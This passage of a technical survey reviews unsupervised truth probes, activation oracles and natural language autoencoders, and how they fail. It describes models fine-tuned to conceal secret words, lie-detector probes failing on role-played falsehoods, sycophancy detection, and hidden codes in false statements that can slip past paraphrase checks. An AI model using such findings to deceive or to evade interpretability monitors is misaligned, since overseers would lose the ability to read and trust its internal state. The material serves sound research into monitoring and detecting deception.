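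p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term, min(h, 1 − h)², is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss. Since p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ both equal h, its answer to every question indicates whether the question has the property.

Take the questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Lisbon in Portugal?", and let the property be that the question names a country:

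| Version | Truth probe | Country probe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 1 |
| Is Lisbon in Portugal? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is Lisbon in Portugal? No | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |

The country probe classifies "Cats are mammals" as false. Reversing its answers corrects that error but makes it classify "Lisbon is in Portugal" as false. Both probes have the lowest possible loss.

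A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a corrected confidence term, because the original rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. The corrected term is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency and confidence terms are each 0.01, so the total loss is 0.02. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. This can be done for each question separately, so for any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

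The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to compute a given property from the hidden states, and its outputs can approach 0 and 1 without reaching them. The property a real probe learns therefore depends on how the model represents the questions, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which properties probes learn.

### Finding Alice's opinion

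In the first experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative. They trained 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, on hidden states from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of the probes detected the inserted word with 100% accuracy, while their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The principal-component method and a standard clustering algorithm also found the word. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the hidden states contained the right answer, but it was less prominent than the inserted word.

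The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was chosen at random, so it gave no information about the review. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

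These probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's opinion. A third experiment removed this shortcut. In a few examples at the start of the prompt, Alice, an anti-capitalist, refused to classify any text as about a company. The prompt then gave a new text that Alice had not yet classified. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give for texts about companies, while staying accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods were mostly accurate on both companies and other topics.

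Ordinary changes of wording can also affect the results. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the methods did better when the prompt told the model to take each question literally. It isn't clear which prompt brings out what the model knows. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that, for three kinds of probe on four models, context irrelevant to a sentence's truth also moved the sentence noticeably along the supposed truth direction.

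Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to remove crude distractions like "Banana", but not simulated characters. A language model has to predict text by people with many different beliefs. It therefore probably represents what a conspiracy theorist or a medieval doctor would consider true, and those beliefs follow the same logic as the model's own.

### Cluster-normalisation

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how an inserted word can affect the difference between the two versions of a question even though it appears in both. Models sometimes represent a combination of features along its own direction. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 2 for "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", and −2 for the other two combinations. Across the whole dataset, this number averages 0 for both the "Yes" and the "No"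 states, so step 3 leaves it unchanged. Within each pair it takes opposite values, as truth does, and its values of ±2 are larger than the ±1 for truth in the earlier example.

The remedy is to normalise the "Banana" prompts and the "Shed" prompts separately. Among the "Banana" prompts, the number is always 2 for "Yes" and −2 for "No", so subtracting the group averages removes it. The decoder doesn't need to know about the two words in advance. Laurito and colleagues find the groups by averaging the two states of each pair and running a clustering algorithm on the results. Every pair contains one true and one false version, so truth should cancel in the average and not affect the clustering. They then normalise the "Yes" and "No" states within each cluster and fit the probe as before.

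They tested this on film reviews with Mistral-7B. The accuracies on the reviews' sentiment, in percent, were:

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 |

Probes trained on labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the repair was only partial. Alice's stated opinion generally had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had found. In the anti-capitalist experiment, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure on any of three models.

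Cluster-normalisation barely changed the effect of prompt wording. On a set of deceptive claims, the top principal component was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with one that attributed the answers to a careful professor, whether or not the researchers clustered the states first. All the prompts in each test had the same introduction, so clustering couldn't group them by that wording. The method can't separate a model's knowledge from the answers it would give as the professor.

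### Tests and successors since 2025

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested which term of the CCS loss was responsible for the method's success. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained only for confidence were between 81% and 100% accurate, close to the full method. Probes trained only for consistency, the logical rule that motivated CCS, averaged between 60% and 70%. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, and in these datasets truth was often one of them.

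Their replacement finds the direction v, of length 1, that makes the sum over all pairs of

(v·x⁺)(v·x⁻)

as negative as possible, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised states. The product is strongly negative when the two versions lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. Standard linear algebra solves this exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. It also produces a ranked list of further directions, which can reveal that a dataset contains more than one contrast.

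One such dataset was COPA, where the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. CCS usually did little better than chance on it. Schouten and Bloem found that the top direction in Llama-2-7b separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, because the two options often differed in that way. Unlike "Banana" or Alice, this distraction was already in the data. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

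Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and related methods on harder and more realistic data, using Llama 3.1. When a prompt mentioned which answer to a maths problem a professor favoured, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning. Cluster-normalisation did not appreciably improve accuracy on the prompts that mentioned the professor. One possible reason is that the distraction was a relation between the professor's answer and the two options, which may not divide the prompts into visible clusters.

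Canavan and colleagues' results on unbalanced data only partly fit the explanation of step 3. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS did much worse, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, it did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised them. All the label-free methods were also too confident about political claims that have no correct answer.

Some of these failures also affect methods that don't use activations. Canavan and colleagues tested one that repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples. It resembles the procedure in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, but it uses less computation. This method also sorted the politicians' statements by political leaning. Combining many probes helped in some tests,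 but no method was reliable. In real use, people would have no correct answers to compare with, so they might not notice the failure.

Labels alone don't solve the problem of simulated characters either. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther and a phrenologist, and tested eight existing probes on the resulting falsehoods. They counted a statement as false if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed, and further tests showed that some responded more to how likely an answer was, or to whether it followed instructions, than to its truth. A new probe passed these tests because it was trained on better-chosen labelled examples, which covered simple facts and included answers that conflicted with the instructions.

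Recent label-free work has moved towards comparing whole situations. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations while it played deceptive characters and subtracted the average for honest ones. This direction ranked lies better than probes trained on a single labelled dataset in three of four models, but failed on Qwen. When models falsely denied knowing something, it mostly tracked the denial's wording. The researchers therefore built a second direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, all followed by the same scripted denial. This second direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies in any model.

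Label-free probing can find a truth direction when truth is the most prominent difference between the texts, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from the activations alone whether this is the case.

### No labels, but chosen inputs

CCS needs no labels, but it does need inputs. Someone has to write the questions, run both versions of each through the model and record which hidden state came from which version. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, makes a similar distinction for a method that compares sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The calculation doesn't use which sentence is true, but the person who wrote the pair had to know. CCS requires less knowledge, because anyone can add "Yes" and "No" to a question without knowing the answer. Even so, its user has query access, and chooses the queries so that truth changes within each pair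 while almost everything else stays the same.

In the two-number example, suppose first that the decoder still has the states in pairs but no longer has a record of which came from "Yes". The differences within the pairs are (10, 2) and (10, −2), each possibly with its signs reversed. Vicidomini proves that these reversals don't affect the strongest direction among the differences, because it depends only on the product ddᵀ for each difference d, and (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. In this example, that direction lies along the first number, which records the final word. The decoder can use it to sort the states into two groups, subtract each group's average and continue with CCS. This doesn't identify which group is "Yes", but the probe's sign was already unknown.

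Real differences in wording can dominate in the same way. When Vicidomini mixed ordinary and negated statements, the strongest direction in a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the negation direction and 0.16 with the truth direction.

Now suppose the decoder also doesn't know which vectors belong together. It has (5, 1), (−5, −1), (5, −1) and (−5, 1) in no particular order. It can still separate the two final words using the first number. If (5, 1) belongs with (−5, −1), the second number changes sign within each pair, as truth must. If (5, 1) belongs with (−5, 1), the second number is the same in both versions, as a question's topic would be. The four vectors are equally consistent with both pairings, so the decoder can't calculate the loss. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, though, and the two versions of a long question differ only in their last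 word, so the decoder could probably match many of them by similarity.

Activations from ordinary text don't provide this help, because they include no matching versions to find. The decoder can look for clusters or for directions with high variance, and one of these may well be related to truth. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders also train without labels on activations like these. But the decoder can't use the rule of logic or the distribution of the activations to determine which direction represents truth and which represents sentiment, topic or somebody's opinion. To find out, it would have to run its own statements through the model or use the weights to trace how each direction affects the output.

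## Asking a language model what an activation contains

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, and a direction found without labels still has to be interpreted. Verbalizers, which are language models that describe activations in words, are meant to be more flexible. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. A user supplies activations from the model under study, called the target, and types a question such as "Is this text about travel?" The oracle does not receive the text. When its answer is correct, it is hard to tell whether the answer reflects the target's internal state, the words the target was processing or facts the oracle had already learned.

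### Patchscopes and LatentQA

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), the first of the oracle's two main predecessors, needs no training. It runs a model on one text, copies a hidden state and pastes it over the hidden state of a placeholder in a second prompt. The second prompt might show several words, each followed by a copy of itself, so that the model continues the pattern by writing whatever the pasted state represents. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", states from successive layers produced Great Britain, then the Great Depression and finally Alexander.

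In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model to answer questions about activations. They placed an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate," before an ordinary message and had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then inserted activations from the message into a copy of the target model and trained the copy to give GPT's answers.

### How an activation oracle works

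An activation oracle is also a copy of the target, with a small set of extra weights that training adjusts. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and the user's question. The activations don't replace the placeholders. The oracle runs the prompt through its first two layers as usual, then adds each activation v to the hidden state h at its placeholder, after scaling v to the length of h:

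h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The remaining layers process this vector like any other. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and scaling lets one oracle take them. Karvonen and colleagues also tried replacing h with the activation, as Pan and colleagues had done, but the activations grew too long during training.

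They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a hidden instruction, taken from LatentQA.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- Context prediction. The oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came just before or just after them. This needs no labels, so any text will do. It accounts for about 600,000 of the examples.

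During training, the decoder therefore has nearly everything on the earlier list of side information, including a copy of the weights, as many pairs of texts and activations as it needs, and labels. Someone who later questions the oracle supplies only the activations and their layer number. Training the oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took only ten hours on one graphics processor.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. On seven classification tasks that the oracles had not been trained on, such as identifying a headline's topic, they beat copies of the models that had not been trained as oracles, which scored close to chance. The main tests used target models fine-tuned to conceal something, and in one of them the oracle named a secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's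 internals. The oracles also made frequent mistakes. They were not trained to express uncertainty, so they usually gave an answer even when they had little evidence for it.

### Text alone does as well

Someone who can already read the target's input needs an oracle only for privileged information, which can be learned from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that common tests of verbalizers don't require privileged information. They examined Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA, using six tasks from earlier work that each ask for a fact about something mentioned in a text, such as the currency of a country.

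For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, with no activations. They also trained a separate network on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then had the ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text. The shares of correct answers for Llama 3 were:

| Fact asked for | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer | Rebuilt text | Original text |
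|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes came last, even though the researchers pasted the state into each of the model's layers in turn and counted the task as solved if any output contained the answer. A second model, Ministral, scored 0.68 from the text alone and 0.61 with the trained verbalizer.

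Equal scores don't prove that the verbalizer works by rebuilding the text. It did better than the text on both questions about athletes and worse on the origins of foods, so it may work slightly differently. But passing a test that a model can pass without any activations is no evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target beyond its input.

### Whose knowledge?

Li and colleagues then needed facts that were stored in the target but not in the verbalizer, so they invented people, generated biographies of them and fine-tuned only the target on these. The target then processed a text that named one of these people, and the verbalizer had to give one of six attributes of that person, such as their country or favourite food.

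When the attributes matched the names, as when someone with a typically Brazilian name came from Brazil, the trained verbalizer got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer gave the attributes that suited the names more often than the ones the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the name. In a third version, where the names and attributes were both made up, it got nothing right.

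In the reverse experiment, which is the clearest, the verbalizer had been trained on the made-up people and the target had not. A faithful verbalizer would have failed every question, because the target had no information about these people. The verbalizer still gave the "correct" attribute between 12% and 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the lower scores could be guesses, but the verbalizer could only have learned those values from its own training.

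The failures on the shuffled and made-up people are harder to interpret, because the target's activations may not have contained the answers. In a version of the experiment with enough people to train a linear probe on the target's activations, the probe was only 18% to 38% accurate. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled experiment, their fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A model that has read only a person's name may not retrieve their favourite food until it is asked about it.

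In that repetition, the oracles for open models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles were trained only on the original models' activations and had no information about the invented people. The improvement is modest, but it is hard to explain unless the oracles got some information from the target's fine-tuning. The strongest replies to Li and colleagues also use fine-tuned models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which uses a related kind of verbalizer called the natural language autoencoder, reports that running one text through three differently fine-tuned models produced three different answers.

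### Text inversion

Karvonen and colleagues use the term text inversion for when a verbalizer answers by reconstructing the text near the activation instead of reading anything further about the target's state. Oracles should be good at text inversion, since most of their training is context prediction. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 on realistic tasks, mostly involving the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

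They rated about half of one set of answers as too vague to be wrong. More specific answers were often false (confabulations). While the target was working out how many ways plates can be arranged in a circle, the oracle described it as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", which is wrong but at least the right kind of mathematics. On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the target as uncertain about the number of fish in a pond and as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".

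Jakkli and colleagues designed three tests in which recovering nearby text would not help. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the target wrote it. It kept giving 10 or 12, including when the correct answers were −8,369 and 2,408. The correct number may have been among its less probable outputs, which the researchers did not check thoroughly.

The second test examined whether the oracle could detect flattery. The researchers found prompts on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the target's answer, although the target's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Given the activations from a whole response, the oracle ranked a response that the hint had changed above an unchanged one 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe reached 77%, but it was tested on the same examples it had been trained on.

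In the third, the target received either a complete problem, such as one giving a pool's length and width, or a version giving only the floor area. The researchers copied phrases like "That means we only need to" from the reasoning about the complete problem into the reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle then received activations for the same words, once when the target had enough information and once when it didn't. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. The activations for such neutral phrases may contain little information about the missing facts, in which case no decoder could have done much better.

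Another experiment changed earlier steps in the target's reasoning but not the words at the tested position. The oracle had to explain why the target was about to reconsider. It correctly changed its explanation in 8 of 15 cases, but all 8 explanations repeated a keyword from just before that position. For instance, when the target checked 17 × 23 by its last digit, the oracle mentioned the digits, which also appeared in the preceding sentence.

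The oracle could also answer from what it had learned in training rather than from the activations. Qwen3 has learned facts about the Tiananmen protests and other subjects censored in China, but it refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. Its oracle is a copy of Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts. Its answers were as good or better when it was given no activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running this check in all future tests and using tasks on which text inversion can't help.

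In one experiment, the oracle did detect something absent from the text. The researchers added a vector representing pirates to the target's activations, but kept it too weak to noticeably change the target's writing. The oracle picked up the change, while a language model that read only the output detected nothing unusual.

### Better training data

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues blamed part of the vagueness on LatentQA. Many of its questions are about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess. The researchers replaced LatentQA with questions about the target's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable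 from that part's activations.

They also trained the oracle to predict context in the target's own writing instead of web text, and gave it activations from five neighbouring layers at once, at twice the previous strength. They built AObench, a set of tests meant to be hard to pass by text inversion, to measure the effect. The original recipe scored 0.244 on its chance-adjusted scale. The new questions raised this to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in usability substantial but the gains in ability marginal. Further training on specific tasks did not make the oracle better than simple linear probes.

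They also argue that the earlier tests underrated the original oracle, which tends to answer "No" to everything. On a similar test of flattery, its answers were right only 50% of the time, but the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" ranked a flattering response above an ordinary one 83% of the time. Jakkli and colleagues also reported ranking scores, so this bias would explain their weak result only if they had ranked the written answers instead of the scores behind them. The original oracle also did better with more activations. When asked why a target was about to reconsider, it averaged 1.3 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.1 with the last fifty. The higher score beat that of an ordinary model given the full text.

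Sampling several answers can help detect confabulation. When the task was to name a secret word, single answers were right 47% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Of the answers that remained, 94% were right, but this filter discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

A different design limits the information the answering model receives. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues train an encoder that reduces each token's activation to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, without access to the question. A second model answers from those concepts alone, so an investigator can inspect the concepts behind each answer. After enough training, the system did about as well as LatentQA at answering questions about the target model's assumptions about a user. The second model can still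 guess, but the visible concepts make a guess easier to spot.

### Blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the particular model being inspected can make the oracle worse at finding the information being sought. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word without saying it. The secret words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, with the same questions and answers as for the original model.

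In the setting where the effect was clearest, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret. The failure depended on the secret of the model the oracle was trained on. When one target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

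Probes could still identify the word from the oracle's hidden states at well above the one-in-five rate of guessing, so the information did reach the oracle. Removing the oracle's extra weights from layers 18 to 23 made it more likely to give the word. The oracle may have learned to disregard the secret because it affected nearly every training activation but never helped answer a training question. The effect was much smaller for targets trained to refuse all questions about their secret, and nobody has yet shown it outside this word game or in another model. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

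### When the text is what's missing

Someone who has activations but not the text wants an oracle to perform text inversion, which is a flaw only when the user already has the text and wants to know about the target's state. In tests by Li and colleagues, answers from the rebuilt text were as accurate as answers from the original, so the activations could fully replace the input for those questions. Jakkli and colleagues had the oracle predict the words before a given passage. Its predictions scored 0.45 for overlap with the real words, compared with 0.20 for a language model that saw only the passage.

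Other objections also matter less when the goal is to learn about the user rather than the target model. Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on activation oracles, warns that an oracle may be too expressive. The target might represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and the oracle might infer this from those facts. The inference would mislead a researcher studying what the target represents, but if correct, it would help someone who wants to know about the user.

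Confabulation, however, becomes more dangerous without the input text, because the decoder has nothing to compare an answer with. The answer about "BANANA", for example, is obviously wrong only if you can see that the problem is about plates.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, therefore make text inversion an explicit first step. The researchers, who also developed Rep2Text, train one model to rebuild a text of up to 64 tokens from the hidden state of its last token. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. To improve the first model, they have it write eight versions of each text and score each one by

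R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A,

where G measures whether the version supports a correct answer about the text's gist, D does the same for a detail, and A measures how well its names and numbers match the original's. They train the model to prefer high-scoring versions to low-scoring ones. Training it only to imitate the best versions hardly helped.

After four rounds, the method scored 0.61 on questions about new texts that Llama 3.1 8B had processed, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an activation oracle. The language model that graded these answers had also supplied the training scores, which may favour the new method. A different model graded a test on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that none of the methods had trained on. The results, from 0 to 1, were:

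| | Activation oracle | LatentQA | Rebuilding the text first | No activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Invented name | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Correct sex | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Age within two years | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Main complaint | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Further finding | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The method avoided false names mostly by leaving names out, and it almost never recovered the right one. It also identified the patient's sex no better than chance. Before preference training it had identified the sex correctly 96% of the time, so the hidden state did contain that information. The scoring rewarded gist, names and numbers, and the model apparently stopped mentioning other details. All the methods had only one hidden state per summary. Given the hidden states at every position and the target model's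 weights, SipIt should recover the names exactly.

### Reading another model's activations

Making an oracle from a copy of the target requires the target's weights, and Li and colleagues found it difficult to use a different model instead. On the six factual tasks, LatentQA's verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84 when one copy of Llama 3 read another's activations, but at most 0.20 when Ministral read them. Two models' hidden states may use different coordinates, as in the rotation example. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why models describe their own activations better than other models can. A model doesn't need to translate its own activations from another model's coordinates, so its advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

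An adapter like the one in Rep2Text can do the translation. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), an adapter let the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations nearly as well as Llama did, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.27 compared to Llama's 0.29, on a scale of 0 to 1. Reading another model's activations required training only a new adapter.

Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of adapter. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.64 on activations from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 0.59 when the Mistral model decoded them itself. Both methods can train their adapters on stored texts and their activations, without the target model's weights. Someone without the weights would still have to obtain many such pairs, since Zhao and colleagues trained on about 166,000 texts.

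## Natural language autoencoders, trained to reconstruct activations

Activation oracles are trained partly on questions with known answers, and researchers can write such questions only about facts they can get from the text or from an instruction. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer trained without questions or answers (Fraser-Taliente et al.). One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward for the description.

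Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Korean or another language to messages written entirely in English. In five such conversations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began. In one of them, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the message reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

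### A round trip through words

Both models start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's vector, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector of the same size as the activation. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train the two models to minimise

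L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z the verbalizer's description of it, AR(z) the reconstructor's output and E the mean over many activations and descriptions. In these terms, the FVE is 1 − L/V, where V is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If V is 0.50 and L is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, because its output is a list of numbers that changes smoothly with its weights. The verbalizer's output is text, and a word can't change slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. The weights affect only the probability of each possible description. The verbalizer therefore needs reinforcement learning, which tries out several descriptions and makes the better ones more likely. For the open models, each step works as follows:

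1. The verbalizer writes a group of descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each one. The description's reward is the squared error with a minus sign.
3. The verbalizer's weights change so that descriptions with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so. If three descriptions have errors of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the first gains and the third loses.
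4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the true activation as the correct answer.

A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial writing style.

That style comes from an earlier stage of training. A plain copy of the target model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense when it does. The researchers therefore cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict the next word. One text about a Korean royal purge broke off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude's first point was that the next word had to complete the dynasty's name, Joseon. The verbalizer was trained to produce Claude's answers from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor was trained to produce the activation from the answers. This typically gave an FVE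 of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Building an NLA this way requires the target model's weights and, for the first stage, texts paired with their activations. The reinforcement learning stage needs text only to produce the activations. Anthropic has released trained NLAs for several open models, so someone with activations from the right layer of one of those models can get descriptions without training an NLA.

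The method requires a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The finished verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that roughly the practical limit.

### What the loss leaves open

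The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode, or the verbalizer could reproduce the input text (text inversion). In some early runs without the summary stage, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the descriptions to a few sentences reduced it much more, but those changes also remove information. The tests therefore gave little evidence of a code in word choice or order.

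Paraphrase tests would probably miss a code made of false statements, because a faithful paraphrase keeps those statements. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in an artificial setting, where small models processed stories and market scenes built from templates. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer, the share of these statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Nobody has shown that such codes arise in a natural language autoencoder for a large model, but swapping the reconstructor is a better test for them than paraphrasing.

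A description can't copy the whole text when the text is longer, as it was in Anthropic's training, but copying the end may be enough for a good score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and reached an FVE of 0.64. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA whose first-stage summaries contained only the paragraph about the final token reached 0.67, compared with 0.70 for full summaries. These results make it less surprising that the NLA trained on deliberately false summaries did almost as well as an ordinary one.

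Reinforcement learning does remove wording that doesn't help reconstruct the activation. In another experiment in the same post, every first-stage summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from all descriptions within the first 100 of 780 training steps. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space that could have held words that distinguish one activation from another. A false statement that varies with the activation can survive, because it may still help with reconstruction.

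### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each one against the original text. Claims about the theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about particular people, places or other entities and 24% for finer details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

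When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several of them were more often true. Deleting true claims from the description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones. These deletion effects were noisy averages, so the effect of deleting a single claim is a poor test of whether that claim is true.

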